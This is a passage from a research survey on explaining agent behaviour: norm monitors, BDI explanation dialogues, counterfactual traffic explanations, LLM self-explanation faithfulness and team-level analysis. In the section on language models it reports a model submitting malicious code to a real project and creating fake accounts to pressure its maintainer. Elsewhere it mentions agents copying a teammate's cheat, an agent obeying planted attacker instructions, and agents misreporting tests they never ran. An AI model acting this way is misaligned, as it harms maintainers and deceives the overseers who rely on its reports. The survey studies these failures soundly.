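- the inner approximation φ⁻ combines the classes that lie entirely within φ;
- the outer approximation φ⁺ combines the classes that overlap φ.

For a prohibition, the designers replace φ with φ⁻, so a ban on the speeds {70, 80} becomes a ban on 80 alone. For an obligation, they use φ⁺, so "drive at 60" becomes "drive at 60 or 70". (The paper prints the other class here, which contradicts its own definition.) The conditions that bring a rule into force shrink in both cases. A deadline shrinks for an obligation, so that the monitor reports a missed deadline only when one has certainly been missed, and grows for a prohibition, so that the new ban never outlasts the original.

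Alechina and colleagues prove that every violation of the new rule is also a violation of the old one, so nobody is punished unfairly. They also prove that any other rule that has this property and can be checked by the camera misses at least as many violations of the old rule. Finding the best approximation can take exponential time.

However, the camera misses everyone who drives at 70. Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which rules are actually in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply, but a driver who knows the approximate rule has less reason to slow down to 60. A few accurate cameras would enforce the true limit, but only where they are installed. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, the monitor itself chooses what to observe within a fixed budget.

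## Reasons: explaining an action by the agent's beliefs and goals

A monitor can prove that a robot entered a forbidden office without explaining why. The robot may have misread its map, obeyed an order or taken a short cut, and each possibility calls for a different response. Someone who sees the robot come out will probably ask why it went in, and expect to hear what it believed and what it was trying to achieve.

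*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People mostly ask for explanations of events they find abnormal or unexpected. The psychologist Fritz Heider suggested that they do this because they want a stable model of someone or something, so that they can predict and control what happens next. A surprise shows that the model needs correcting.

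A question about an unexpected action usually contains a comparison, because the questioner expected something else. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and what the questioner expected the "foil". If Elizabeth opens the door, "because she was hot" explains why she did not leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for either.

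The foil can be another action, another agent or another time. If robot B stops in a corridor, somebody may ask why it stopped instead of driving on, why it stopped when the other robots did not, or why it stopped today but not yesterday. Anomaly detectors compare agents with their peers or with their own past runs, so the kind of alarm suggests which question an engineer will ask. If a person asks only "why did B stop?", the program has to infer the foil. When the question includes the foil, the answer can be shorter because it has to give only the difference between the two cases.

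### Reasons and causes

In 1944, Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. The viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities. Heider later argued that intentional behaviour differs from physical movement because an agent that fails to reach its goal one way will try another. For example, Romeo would climb a wall or knock it down to reach Juliet, but iron filings drawn towards a magnet would stop at the wall.

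The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes several kinds of explanation that people give for behaviour. The last column applies them to robot B.

| Explanation | What it refers to | Why B took the back corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The beliefs and desires on which the agent acted | It wanted to reach room 312 and believed the main corridor was blocked |
| Causal history of the reason | The background to those beliefs and desires | Its designers made it avoid crowds |
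| Enabling factor | What allowed an intentional action to succeed | The door to the back corridor was open |
| Cause | What produced unintentional behaviour | A worn wheel pulled it to the left |

People also explain the actions of groups in these terms. Miller describes a study in which participants explained why everyone in a department store had come. For unrelated shoppers, they tended to mention background factors such as a sale, but for a group of friends they mentioned a shared wish to spend the day together. They attributed even more intention to groups acting jointly than to individuals. Someone watching a team of agents may therefore assume the agents agreed on a plan when they only copied each other, as Vaid's programming agents did with a teammate's cheat.

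### Agents programmed with beliefs and goals

Some agents have reasons in a fairly literal sense, because their programs choose actions by consulting a list of beliefs and goals. Engineers call them belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, after the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues describe the usual cycle in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*. The agent updates its beliefs and goals from what it perceives, finds plans that suit them, and commits to one, which becomes its intention. It then performs the next action or, if the next step is a subgoal, looks for a plan to achieve it.

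Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, use a very small language of this kind. A program is a list of plans in order of preference, and the agent always selects the first plan whose conditions match its beliefs. A rover that has to collect a sample has these plans, among others:

- If the terrain is safe, the rover is at the start and its goal is to reach the sampling site, it drives to a waypoint.
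- If the terrain is safe, the rover is at the waypoint and its goal is to reach the sampling site, it drives to the site.
- If the rover is at the site and its goal is to take a sample, it drills.

Each plan also updates the rover's beliefs, for example by recording that it has left the start. If two observers apply the rules correctly but disagree about what the rover will do, they must be assuming different plans, a different order of plans, or different beliefs and perceptions.

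### Finding where two accounts diverge

Dennis and Oren use this fact to design a dialogue between a person and an agent. The person and the agent each have their own version of the run, which lists the beliefs, the selected plan and the action at every point in time. Neither sees the other's version at first, but each statement reveals a little more of the speaker's version.

The dialogue starts with a question about why the agent did or did not do something at a particular time. A participant explains an action by naming the plan that produced it, the choice of a plan by listing the beliefs that satisfied its conditions, and a belief by identifying the perception or earlier plan that created it. The other participant can accept an answer, ask for a further explanation, or give a conflicting account.

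Suppose the rover stops at the waypoint, but the person expected it to drive on at time 17. The person asks why it didn't drive on, and the rover asks why the person thinks it should have. The person answers that the rover should have selected the second plan at time 16. When the rover asks why, the person lists the three beliefs that the plan requires.

| Required belief | Person's version | Rover's version |
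|---|---|---|
| The rover is at the waypoint | true since 14 | agrees |
| Its goal is to reach the sampling site | true since 11 | agrees |
| The terrain is safe | true since 6 | false since 15 |

The person asks why the last belief is false, and the rover replies that it perceived unsafe terrain at time 15. The explanation ends there because perceptions come from outside the program. The person now knows that the rover's action surprised them only because they were unaware of this perception.

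Every such dialogue ends, because the explanations lead back to earlier and earlier times and the run has a beginning. Dennis and Oren also show that if the participants disagree about an action, a dialogue exists that leads to the root of the disagreement. The root is a perception, a plan that one of them does not know about, or a difference in the order of the plans. To find it, participants should never accept a statement they disagree with and should always ask for the reason behind it. In another example, a robot at a nuclear waste store inspects the barrels when the person expected it to inspect the wall. Both inspections are due, and the dialogue reveals that the person had their priorities reversed.

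The "human" in these dialogues is a second program, and the statements are in formal notation. Both participants must apply the rules without mistakes, which real people would not always do. A single dialogue may find only one of several disagreements, in which case the person has to correct that one and start another dialogue.

The dialogue also has a more basic limit, because it explains the rover's behaviour without showing whether the rover's belief was true. The terrain may be safe and the sensor broken. Kaminka and Tambe's helicopter pilots had the same problem, since a contradiction between two pilots' beliefs did not show which pilot was right.

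### Code, design and domain

Telling people that a rover's plan lost priority at time 16 may help a programmer but not a geologist waiting for a sample. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes explaining the same run at three levels. Software logs the agent's internal events and turns them into a narrative, a sequence of sentences about what happened. The explanation of an event is the part of the narrative that contains its causes. For example, if a self-driving car turns left, the explanation might include a new belief about traffic on the main road and the decision that followed.

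Each level's narrative builds on the one below it, leaving out technical detail and adding knowledge the reader needs. The last column shows what each level might contain if robot B stopped beside the shelf.

| Level | Reader | Main concepts | Possible account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | Events in the agent's programming language | The action "open tray" failed, and the program suspended the intention to deliver |
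| Design | Software designer | Beliefs, goals and intentions | B believes its tray is stuck and intends to get help |
| Domain | User | The purpose of the system | The parcel for room 312 will be late because the robot needs help |

The implementation level helps the developer find the failed action in the code. Without knowing the programming language, a designer can use the next level to check whether asking for help was the intended response. At the domain level, the recipient learns what the stop means for the delivery.

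Yan and colleagues built a prototype for agents written in Jason, a BDI programming language, but it covers only the implementation and design levels. The domain level needs information missing from the logs, such as who is waiting for a parcel and what counts as late. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in a summary under the same title, suggest taking this information from the descriptions of typical uses that designers write when they plan a system. They also note that the framework explains individual agents but not yet the interactions between them.

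The quality of an explanation depends on how the software decides that one event caused another. At the implementation level, the prototype links each event to the nearest goal that belongs to the same intention. At the design level, it links an action to an intention and the intention to a goal. These rules identify an action's goal, but they can fail to explain why the agent chose that action over a particular alternative (the foil). If somebody asks why B took the back corridor instead of the main one, the goal of delivering the parcel doesn't explain the choice, because B would have had that goal in either corridor. The answer has to include B's belief that the main corridor was blocked.

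### When the reason is another agent's request

In a team, an agent's goal may have come from somebody else. Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, extends a formal theory of causes so that an intention can be an effect. In this theory, an action a is the primary cause of an effect φ if

- φ was false immediately before a;
- φ was true immediately after a;
- φ remained true until the end of the run.

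Earlier actions are also causes if they made action a possible or enabled it to have this effect. Roughly, an agent intends φ if φ happens in every future that the agent considers possible and that satisfies its goals. If its goals conflict, those with higher priority come first.

Khan's example is a rescue drone that has to reach a destination by way of location L1.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The drone takes off |
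| 1 | The controller informs it of a thunderstorm at L1 |
| 2 | The controller asks it to visit another location, L2 |
| 3–4 | The controller sends similar messages to a second drone |
| 5 | The first drone flies to L2 |
| 6 | It flies on to its destination |

The flight at time 5 caused the visit to L2, but this is too obvious to be useful. Khan therefore adds a program that recognises the intention behind an action, but does not specify how the program works. For the flight, the program returns the intention to visit L2. Khan then derives that the request at time 2 caused this intention, so the request explains the flight. The analysis could continue from one team member to another by asking what caused the request, such as the controller's own intentions, which might include a commitment to safety.

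The example may not support this conclusion. The only routes to the destination go through L1 or L2, and the drone cannot fly to a place where it knows there is a storm. After the warning at time 1, every future in which it reaches its destination includes a visit to L2. By Khan's definition, the drone therefore seems to intend the visit before it receives the request, which would make the warning the cause. If so, withdrawing the request would not prevent the detour.

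Khan presents the work as preliminary and assumes that drones always give a request the highest priority. If agents can refuse, the explanation must also include the agent's reason for complying. That reason would be essential if an agent obeyed instructions planted by an attacker, since the request explains what the agent did but not why it trusted the sender.

### Do reasons help a team?

Harbers and colleagues tested whether people work better with an agent that gives its reasons. Sixteen people each played two rounds of a computer game with a BDI agent as their partner. The pair had to find six coloured blocks in a set of rooms and deliver them in a fixed order as quickly as possible. The players could not see each other, and only one could be in a room at a time, so they had to coordinate by sending messages.

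In both rounds, the agent reported what it had found and what it was doing. In one round, it also gave the goal behind each action, for example that it was going to a room to look for an orange block. Each person took part in both rounds and so served as their own comparison, and the researchers varied the order of the rounds to balance out any effect of practice.

The explanations made no measurable difference to speed, with pairs taking 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 without. However, people gave higher ratings to the statement that they had a good idea of what the agent was doing, averaging 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without. Fifteen of the 16 thought the agent that gave explanations provided the right amount of information, while ten thought the other agent provided too little.

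Harbers and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations may have taken as much time as they saved. The game may also have been too simple, since players could usually guess the agent's goal from its action, and many assumed from the start that it would cooperate. The explanations might have been more useful if the agent had had an unexpected weakness, such as colour-blindness.

The study was also small, and completion times varied by around 100 seconds, so it could easily have missed an average difference of a minute. The improvement in understanding is tentative too, because it was the only significant result among seven ratings. People's ratings of how well they understood the agent's reasons hardly changed, from 5.7 without explanations to 5.9 with them. The results give some evidence that reasons make an agent easier to follow, but none that they make the team faster.

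### When a language model gives its reasons

A BDI agent's explanation can cite the beliefs and goals that the program used to choose the action. A language model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the reason it gives may have had no influence on what it did. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects how the model made its decision, from a plausible one, which sounds reasonable to people.

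Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they test explanations indirectly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model cites a patient's age as a reason for diagnosing heart disease, that explanation should help an observer predict its diagnosis for a younger patient.

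They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions based on seven collections of data, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. For each question, they chose a similar case that differed in at most two features. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to the similar case, both with and without its explanation of the original answer. The measure is

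gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation produced. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20 per cent.

Explanations helped with every model, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

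The wider results give little support to the idea that models hide their biases, even if such cases might suggest it. In predictions of income, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the person's education changed as when it did not. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

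Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of their own reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, and they attribute this to self-knowledge. But the result may not require introspection. The tendencies that lead a model to use a patient's age in a diagnosis could also make it more likely to mention age in its explanation, even if it has no access to how it made the diagnosis.

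The two kinds of test also show different effects of model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can edit an input to change its own answer. Success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in both families of openly available models, steadily in Qwen 3 and less consistently in Gemma 3, but found no clear trend among commercial models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

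*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per input, so some apparently misleading explanations may reflect chance. Their questions were also short and self-contained, and the gains may be smaller for an agent in a team, which may act on hundreds of earlier messages.

An agent may act harmfully even when it has an accurate view of what is harmful. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that during a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in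 cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Engineers can check part of a language-model agent's account against its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares an agent's stated plan and final report with the tool calls made in between. The surrounding software records these calls, so the agent cannot embellish them. Engineers can also generate the account from the log, much as Yan and colleagues do for BDI agents. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) does this by converting the trace into a structured summary and then writing a narrative from it. To test the summaries, people reconstruct the same information from the original traces without seeing the generated versions.

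A log can show that an agent never ran the tests it reported running, but not whether it skipped them because it was short of time or because it expected them to fail. To find out which, an engineer would have to change one of the conditions, such as the time limit, and see whether the agent still skipped the tests.

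## Causes: explaining an action by what other agents did

A simulator can test why a self-driving car changed lanes by replaying the scene with another driver behaving differently. If the car then stays in its lane, that driver's original behaviour helps to explain the lane change.

### Replaying the last few seconds

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a program called CEMA that works this way. CEMA is based on Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas's psychological theory that people choose a cause by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factor correlates most strongly with the outcome.

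In one of their examples, a self-driving car is in the right-hand lane and wants to go straight on at a junction. Car 1 cuts in from the left and slows down to turn right. The self-driving car moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA finds the answer in four steps:

1. It rolls the scene back to a time τ before the lane change began.
2. It samples K possible futures from that time, using a model that predicts what every car might do. Each future is a draw from p(s_{τ+1:n} | s_{1:τ}), the probability of the later states given the earlier ones. The tests used K = 100.
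3. For each future, it records whether the lane change happened (y = 1) or not (y = 0). It also records a list of rewards r, which covers travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination.
4. It compares the futures that contain the lane change with those that do not.

The comparison gives two kinds of explanation. One refers to the car's goals and uses the difference in average rewards,

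E[r | y = 1] − E[r | y = 0].

The reward with the largest difference, positive or negative, becomes the explanation. In the example it is travel time. The other kind refers to what other cars did. CEMA describes each future by yes-or-no features x₁, …, x_m, such as "car 1 is slower than us", and fits the equation

log(P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_mx_m.

A large positive weight means that the lane change is more likely when that feature is present, with the other features held constant.

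Some invented figures show how both calculations work. The times are averages for each group.

| What car 1 does | Futures with lane change | Futures without | Time with lane change | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 45 | 5 | 22 s | 30 s |
| Keeps its speed | 5 | 45 | 21 s | 20 s |

The self-driving car changes lanes in 90 per cent of the futures in which car 1 brakes and in 10 per cent of the others. If car 1's braking is the only feature, its weight is log(9) − log(1/9), or about 4.4, so the braking is a strong candidate for the cause.

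Changing lanes saves eight seconds whenever car 1 brakes, but the rewards misleadingly suggest that it adds almost a second, because the average time is 21.9 seconds with a lane change and 21.0 without. Gyevnar and colleagues subtract one average from the other, a method taken from randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. In these invented futures, the car changes lanes mostly when traffic is already slow, so the two groups differ in more than the lane change.

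CEMA's choice of τ should reduce this problem. For questions about goals, CEMA rolls back only to just before the lane change, when car 1 may already be braking in every future. For questions about other cars, it rolls back to the start of the self-driving car's previous action, so the futures also differ in what car 1 did before the lane change.

CEMA also analyses the time before the lane change began separately from the time after. Otherwise, a feature that encourages the action early on and discourages it later could appear to have no effect. In the example, the earlier part shows that car 1 was faster and cut in, and the later part shows that it slowed down. CEMA's answers are that changing lanes will save time and that car 1 will be slower because it will turn right. If car 1 had not cut in, the self-driving car would have gone straight on.

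### How well CEMA's explanations did

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four traffic scenes, and its explanations agreed with those of experts. They then added two lanes and more traffic to the lane-change scene, for a total of 20 vehicles. CEMA had to consider 180 features, most of them irrelevant, but it still found the main causes with far fewer than 100 simulated futures.

To compare CEMA with people, the researchers asked 54 participants to explain the scenes in their own words and kept 25 of the best for each scene. Another 200 participants rated samples of these and CEMA's explanations, which the survey did not always mark as CEMA's. Human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. But when the survey did not mark CEMA's explanations, the human explanations scored significantly lower.

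Participants who rated their trust in self-driving cars after reading the explanations gave ratings 0.11 points higher than those who did so beforehand. The difference is small, and CEMA's explanations may not account for all of it, because participants read a mixture of human and computer explanations.

### A language model that questions the simulator

CEMA samples many futures and then looks for patterns in them. AXIS, which Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, lets a language model choose which alternatives to simulate. The model has four commands:

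- "add" puts another vehicle into the scene;
- "remove" takes one out;
- "whatif" makes a vehicle perform a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time;
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing.

The model has at most ten rounds. In each round, it gives one command, reads a text description of the result and writes a draft explanation. It can stop early if it has enough information. After the last round, it writes a final explanation based on all the rounds.

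In the lane-change scene, the model might first remove car 1, after which the self-driving car stays in its lane. It might then force the self-driving car to stay in its lane with car 1 present, which makes the journey slower and less safe. Finally, it might look up a third car, which was giving way at the junction and had no influence. Removing car 1 changes only that car and whatever follows from its absence, so this test avoids comparing groups of futures that differ in other ways. But each command yields a single simulated run, which does not show how often the result would occur.

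The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenes. In five scenes everyone drove sensibly, in two another driver behaved irrationally, and in three a vehicle was hidden from view. The researchers compared these explanations with those the same models gave without a simulator. Another model, Claude 3.5, judged how correct each explanation was and used the explanations to predict a vehicle's destination and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options for each. The first figure in each cell is without the simulator and the second is with it.

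| Model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Destination predicted | Manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS improved judged correctness by at least 7.7 per cent for all five models and destination prediction by 23 per cent for four. The printed scores give a slightly smaller gain in correctness for DeepSeek-R1, about 7.2 per cent. These gains are relative. The 23 per cent figure corresponds to GPT-4.1's rise from 59 to 73 per cent, and three other models gained more.

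An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) lists 22 questions about the ten scenes, so GPT-4.1's explanations led to only about three more correct predictions of destinations.

The comparison of correctness also gives AXIS an advantage. For each question, the researchers used AXIS's explanation from the round that the judge scored highest, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt. Averaging over all rounds removes this advantage, and AXIS still scored higher with every model in the lane-change scene, although DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 4.33 to 4.36. The destination predictions are better evidence because they were not used to select the explanations. Without any explanation, the judge predicted 56 per cent of the destinations correctly, and explanations written without the simulator hardly changed this.

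### A language model as judge

Using a language model as the judge let the researchers score hundreds of explanations without recruiting people. To rate correctness, Claude 3.5 received the data about the scene, an expert's description of the causes, the question and the explanation, so its score depends on the expert's description being right. In the earlier version of the paper, the printed description of the first scene has the car moving left, although it actually moves right to prepare for a right turn. The judge might mark down a correct explanation for contradicting such a mistake.

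The judge also rated how satisfying, detailed, complete and trustworthy each explanation seemed. By this measure, AXIS made the explanations worse with three of the five models. Gyevnár and colleagues read the judge's reasons and found that it often faulted explanations for lacking exact times and distances, which people may find superfluous. The judge also seemed to make worse predictions from long explanations that mentioned many causes.

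Predicting a destination is a more objective test because each question has one right answer, but an explanation that helps Claude 3.5 may not help a passenger. The researchers recommend comparing the judge's scores with people's scores. People have already rated CEMA's explanations, but they rated how good the explanations seemed, and an explanation can seem good and still be wrong.

### When the model of the other driver is wrong

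Both programs depend on predictions of how other agents behave, and people usually ask for explanations when something unexpected happens. Sometimes the action surprises only the passenger. In the lane-change scene, CEMA simulates the self-driving car with the same planning software that chose the action, so it should predict the lane change well. But the prediction fails if another driver does something to which the model gives zero probability.

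In one of CEMA's test scenes, the self-driving car turns right at a crossroads without stopping, although another car has priority. The other car has stopped, and the planner infers that it is waiting for oncoming traffic to pass before turning left. When the passenger asks whether turning right could have caused a collision, CEMA replies that it could not, because the other car was turning left and had stopped.

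AXIS's tests include almost the same scene with a different ending. The other car stops, then speeds up, drives straight on and collides with the self-driving car. The expert explains that the self-driving car wrongly assumed the other would give way. CEMA's answer from the first scene would have been just as confident if given shortly before this collision.

In the two scenes with irrational drivers, the language models mostly failed to account for the irrational behaviour and never queried the simulator about what would happen if a vehicle behaved irrationally. In the collision scene, three of the five models had lower average correctness over all AXIS rounds than without the simulator. This is weak evidence, because each model had answered only two questions without the simulator. The models also either overlooked hidden vehicles or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

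Gyevnar and colleagues did test how CEMA copes with inaccurate predictions. If the model gives a driver's d possible choices the probabilities θ₁, …, θ_d, they replace each with

φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα).

A larger α makes the probabilities more equal. At α = 31.62, the largest value tested, the probability of one of three choices drops from 90 per cent to 34 per cent. CEMA's explanations hardly changed. One likely reason is that the feature weights measure how the self-driving car reacts to braking, and that reaction depends little on how often other cars brake in the simulations.

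This shows that CEMA can tolerate wrong probabilities, but the test did not remove any choices. If the list for a stopped car contains only turning left and waiting, no value of α will make the car drive straight. The researchers assume that the model gives some probability to every relevant alternative and consider this easy to achieve.

A surprise is itself evidence against the model. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a model of the other drivers is right. The model gives a certain manoeuvre a probability of 1 per cent, but if the model is wrong, the probability is 20 per cent. After seeing the manoeuvre, the engineer should be only

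(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 31 per cent

sure that the model is right. An explanation that relies on the model should lose credibility accordingly.

A manoeuvre with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in any of 100 simulated futures. CEMA would then have no futures with the manoeuvre to compare with those without it. As a check, the explanation program could report how many simulated futures contain what actually happened. If almost none do, the engineer should question the model before accepting an explanation based on it.

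Developers of a team of language-model agents can avoid part of the problem by rerunning the actual agents, as in tests of which agent is to blame for a failed run. They still need a model of any users or outside agents that took part.

### Explaining the play of a whole team

ISAAC, a program from the late 1990s, could answer some "what if" questions about a team without simulating it. It analysed matches in RoboCup, a competition for robot and simulated football teams, to help developers improve their teams. It used only records of play, so it could also analyse opponents whose programs were secret.

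ISAAC examined each team at three levels:

- For individual actions, such as shots at goal, it learned rules that separated successes from failures.
- For interactions between players, it searched for patterns of play that often led to success.
- For whole matches, it learned which statistics went with winning and losing, then wrote a short match report based on the rule that fitted the result.

To suggest improvements, ISAAC changed one condition of a rule at a time and looked for recorded cases that matched the new rule. A developer could then watch successful and unsuccessful shots that differed mainly in that condition. The examples came from real play, so the suggestions were within the players' abilities. However, ISAAC could not suggest a change that no player had tried, and the shots might differ in other ways that mattered.

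One analysis revealed a weakness in the shooting of Andhill, the 1997 runner-up, that surprised its developer. ISAAC's rules about shots and defence predicted wins and losses at the 1999 competition with 70 per cent accuracy. Its rules for whole matches correctly classified 87 per cent of the matches they were learned from, but only 72 per cent of new ones.

In a survey of about 20 people, 85 per cent rated the match reports good or very good. One report attributed a 7–0 win partly to the winners keeping the ball in their opponents' half for 84 per cent of the match. Keeping the ball there may be a result of the winners' superiority as much as a cause of the score.

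For agents that learned to cooperate by trial and error, even the developers may not know what the team's strategy is. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, turn recordings of such teams into a timetable of joint actions. A memory network first groups similar events and similar episodes. The program then divides the episodes into intervals, averages the events in each, keeps only the actions that at least two agents perform, and merges repetitions. The result for four tanks in the strategy game StarCraft II was:

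| Time steps | Joint action | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Move west | Keep away from the enemy |
| 4–6 | Move north and south | Spread out |
| 7–9 | Move west | Keep away from the enemy |
| 10–12 | Move east | Advance |
| 13–30 | Fire at enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Concentrate fire |

The researchers tested whether the timetable had captured the strategy by making the tanks follow the timetable. In ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, the tanks won 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the original team. Without the spreading out, they won only 19.8 per cent of the time. Smaller changes to the early moves reduced the figure to 88.1 or 69.9 per cent, depending on the change.

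This test is stricter than asking people whether an explanation sounds right. Wai and colleagues did that too, and their 31 participants gave median ratings of 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5. The changes show that spreading out matters to tanks that follow a fixed timetable, but the original team might have adapted and still won. The timetable works partly because this battle varies little between episodes. The timetable also leaves out the circumstances that call for each action, so it cannot explain what the team would do if an enemy appeared somewhere else.

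Developers may also want to know how much a single agent contributed to a result. *MACIE* (2025) replaces one agent's actions with those of a baseline, such as acting at random or doing nothing, and simulates how the others respond. The estimated contribution depends on both the baseline and the model of the other agents. For example, if robot B delivers ten parcels, its contribution is ten compared with doing nothing, but two compared with an older version that would have delivered eight.

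### Can an organisation explain what its members do?

Suppose only one robot may be at the shelf at a time. Robot A waits with a parcel while robot B collects other parcels, then B waits while A puts its parcel down. This slows deliveries, although both robots work correctly and neither intends the delay.

Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that explanations of individual agents are not enough in such cases. Their example is a fall in productivity after some operators postpone a task and a manager follows a new procedure. The argument can be set out as follows:

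1. Each member acted for local reasons, and none intended productivity to fall.
2. Explaining the members one by one gives only those local reasons.
3. The fall results from the combined behaviour of many members working within an organisation.
4. Therefore, an explanation of the fall has to include the organisation.

They describe an organisation by its purpose, structure, function and regulation. For the robots, the purpose is to deliver parcels, the structure is the roles of carrier and distributor, the function is the handover at the shelf, and the regulation is the rule that only one robot may be there.

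One reply is that premise 2 is too strong, because organisations act only through agents. The rule about the shelf has no effect until a robot follows it, and a complete record of what each robot did, including how each responded to the other, would explain the whole delay. Premise 2 holds for explanations that give only an agent's own beliefs and goals, but a causal explanation such as CEMA's can also include what other agents did.

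Yan and colleagues mention a view from the philosopher John Searle that partly supports this reply. On his view, people develop dispositions that are sensitive to an institution's rules. The rules explain these dispositions, which in turn explain what people do, so rules have their effect through the people who have learned to live with them. The paper also describes organisations that nobody designed, such as ant colonies, whose structure is a pattern an observer finds in the behaviour of individuals.

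The reply shows that organisations do not need to be causes separate from their members, but they can still be useful in explanations. Suppose the delay remains when the building's manager replaces robot A with another carrier that follows the same rule, but disappears when the manager allows two robots at the shelf. The rule is then a better explanation than anything specific to robot A. If replacing A removes the delay and changing the rule does not, the explanation is something specific to A.

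The same test could be applied to the fall in productivity by changing either the manager's procedure or the staff while keeping the other fixed. Yan and colleagues report no such experiment. In a simulation, the test would again depend on how well the model predicts what the new robot does, or how the staff respond to a different procedure.

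## Using explanations to monitor and correct agents

An agent that acts on an explanation relies on assumptions it has not confirmed by observation. If it keeps checking those assumptions while it acts, it can change course when they turn out to be false. GATAR did this in the mine-clearing simulation by adding the claims in its explanation to its expectations. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) describes an agent that also keeps a goal ready for each rival explanation.

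### The archer and the trap

Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which a character called Steve explores a simulated world and gathers resources. Steve has to collect seven pieces of wood. On the way to a tree, he expects his health to be at least 30 but finds it lower. DiscoverHistory, the program that reconstructs hidden events, produces two explanations.

| | Archer | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed fact p | A skeleton archer is on a neighbouring tile | An arrow trap is on a neighbouring tile |
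| Event | The archer shot Steve | Steve set off the trap |
| Goal g | No archer there | No trap there |
| Remedy | Shoot the archer with a bow | Disarm the trap with an axe |

Each explanation yields a monitor (p, gₐ, g), where gₐ is the general goal of dealing with the surprise. The agent then follows these steps:

1. It ranks the explanations, for example by likelihood or danger, and pursues the goal of the first one.
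2. If it comes to believe an assumed fact p, it switches to the goal g that belongs to p.
3. If it comes to believe that p is false, it drops g. If g was its current goal, it takes up the next one on the list.
4. If no goals remain, it abandons gₐ.

Suppose Steve first hunts for an archer, looks at the neighbouring tile and sees nobody. The monitor drops that goal, and he looks for a trap instead. Checking only the plan would not be enough, because Steve may have a working bow and a clear path but nothing to shoot.

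The second step assumes that a trap Steve finds caused the injury, but an archer may also be nearby. If Steve finds both, the algorithm as printed has him respond to whichever comes later on the list, even if the other is more dangerous. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that future versions calculate the probability of each explanation.

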